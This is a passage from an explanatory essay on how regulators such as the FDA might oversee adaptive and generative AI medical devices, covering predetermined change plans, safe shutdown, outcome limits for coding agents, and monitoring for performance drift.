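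The main objection to declared limits is that people set them using what they know at the time, while adaptive automation is supposed to be most useful when something happens that they did not know about. Freyer and colleagues make the same point about change plans, which cover only what a maker can anticipate when it applies to the regulator. They add that US makers have found the plans only as flexible as the regulator is willing to accept. One of the paper's authors works for Philips, which makes medical devices, and makers have an interest in looser rules. The point about anticipation still holds, because nobody can write a specific test for a change they have not thought of.

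Defenders of limits can reply that a system does not need to handle every unforeseen condition if it can stop safely when it meets one. If the intensive care software fails its tests, the hospital can switch it off and rely on its ordinary monitors and nurses. The FDA suggests that makers consider whether they will be able to return devices to an earlier version. Stopping safely is harder for an airliner. The computers on Air France flight 447 detected that their speed data had become unreliable and handed the plane back to the crew, who then lost control of it.

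Another option is to limit the results and leave the system free to choose its methods. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, teams building coding agents could let them try many approaches, because a program that fails to compile or fails its tests never reaches customers. The teams have to know what a bad result looks like, but they don't have to foresee each approach. This works less well where errors take a long time to appear. A team whose agent handles insurance said it learns of mistakes through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients' treatment, after the harm has happened.

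Some systems can also change without anyone modifying them. Freyer and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that consults PubMed, an online database of medical research. Its advice may change as new papers appear, even if its model and instructions stay the same. A plan that lists changes to the model would not cover these changes in advice.

Regulators have started to look for alternatives. On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. The FDA considers testing every possible input impractical, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of its medical knowledge and safety, and its maker would then show that it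 works with real patients or in realistic conditions.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), an expert on medical device regulation, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA might need new legal powers to do this, and that it has been reluctant to do so even though earlier guidance allowed it. Lenz also points out that companies now usually retest a device when they change its design, but the performance of generative AI can drift without any distinct change. The FDA's suggestions include repeating the standard tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the output. A hospital that tests its software once a month could still take almost a month to notice that the software has started to miss more emergencies.
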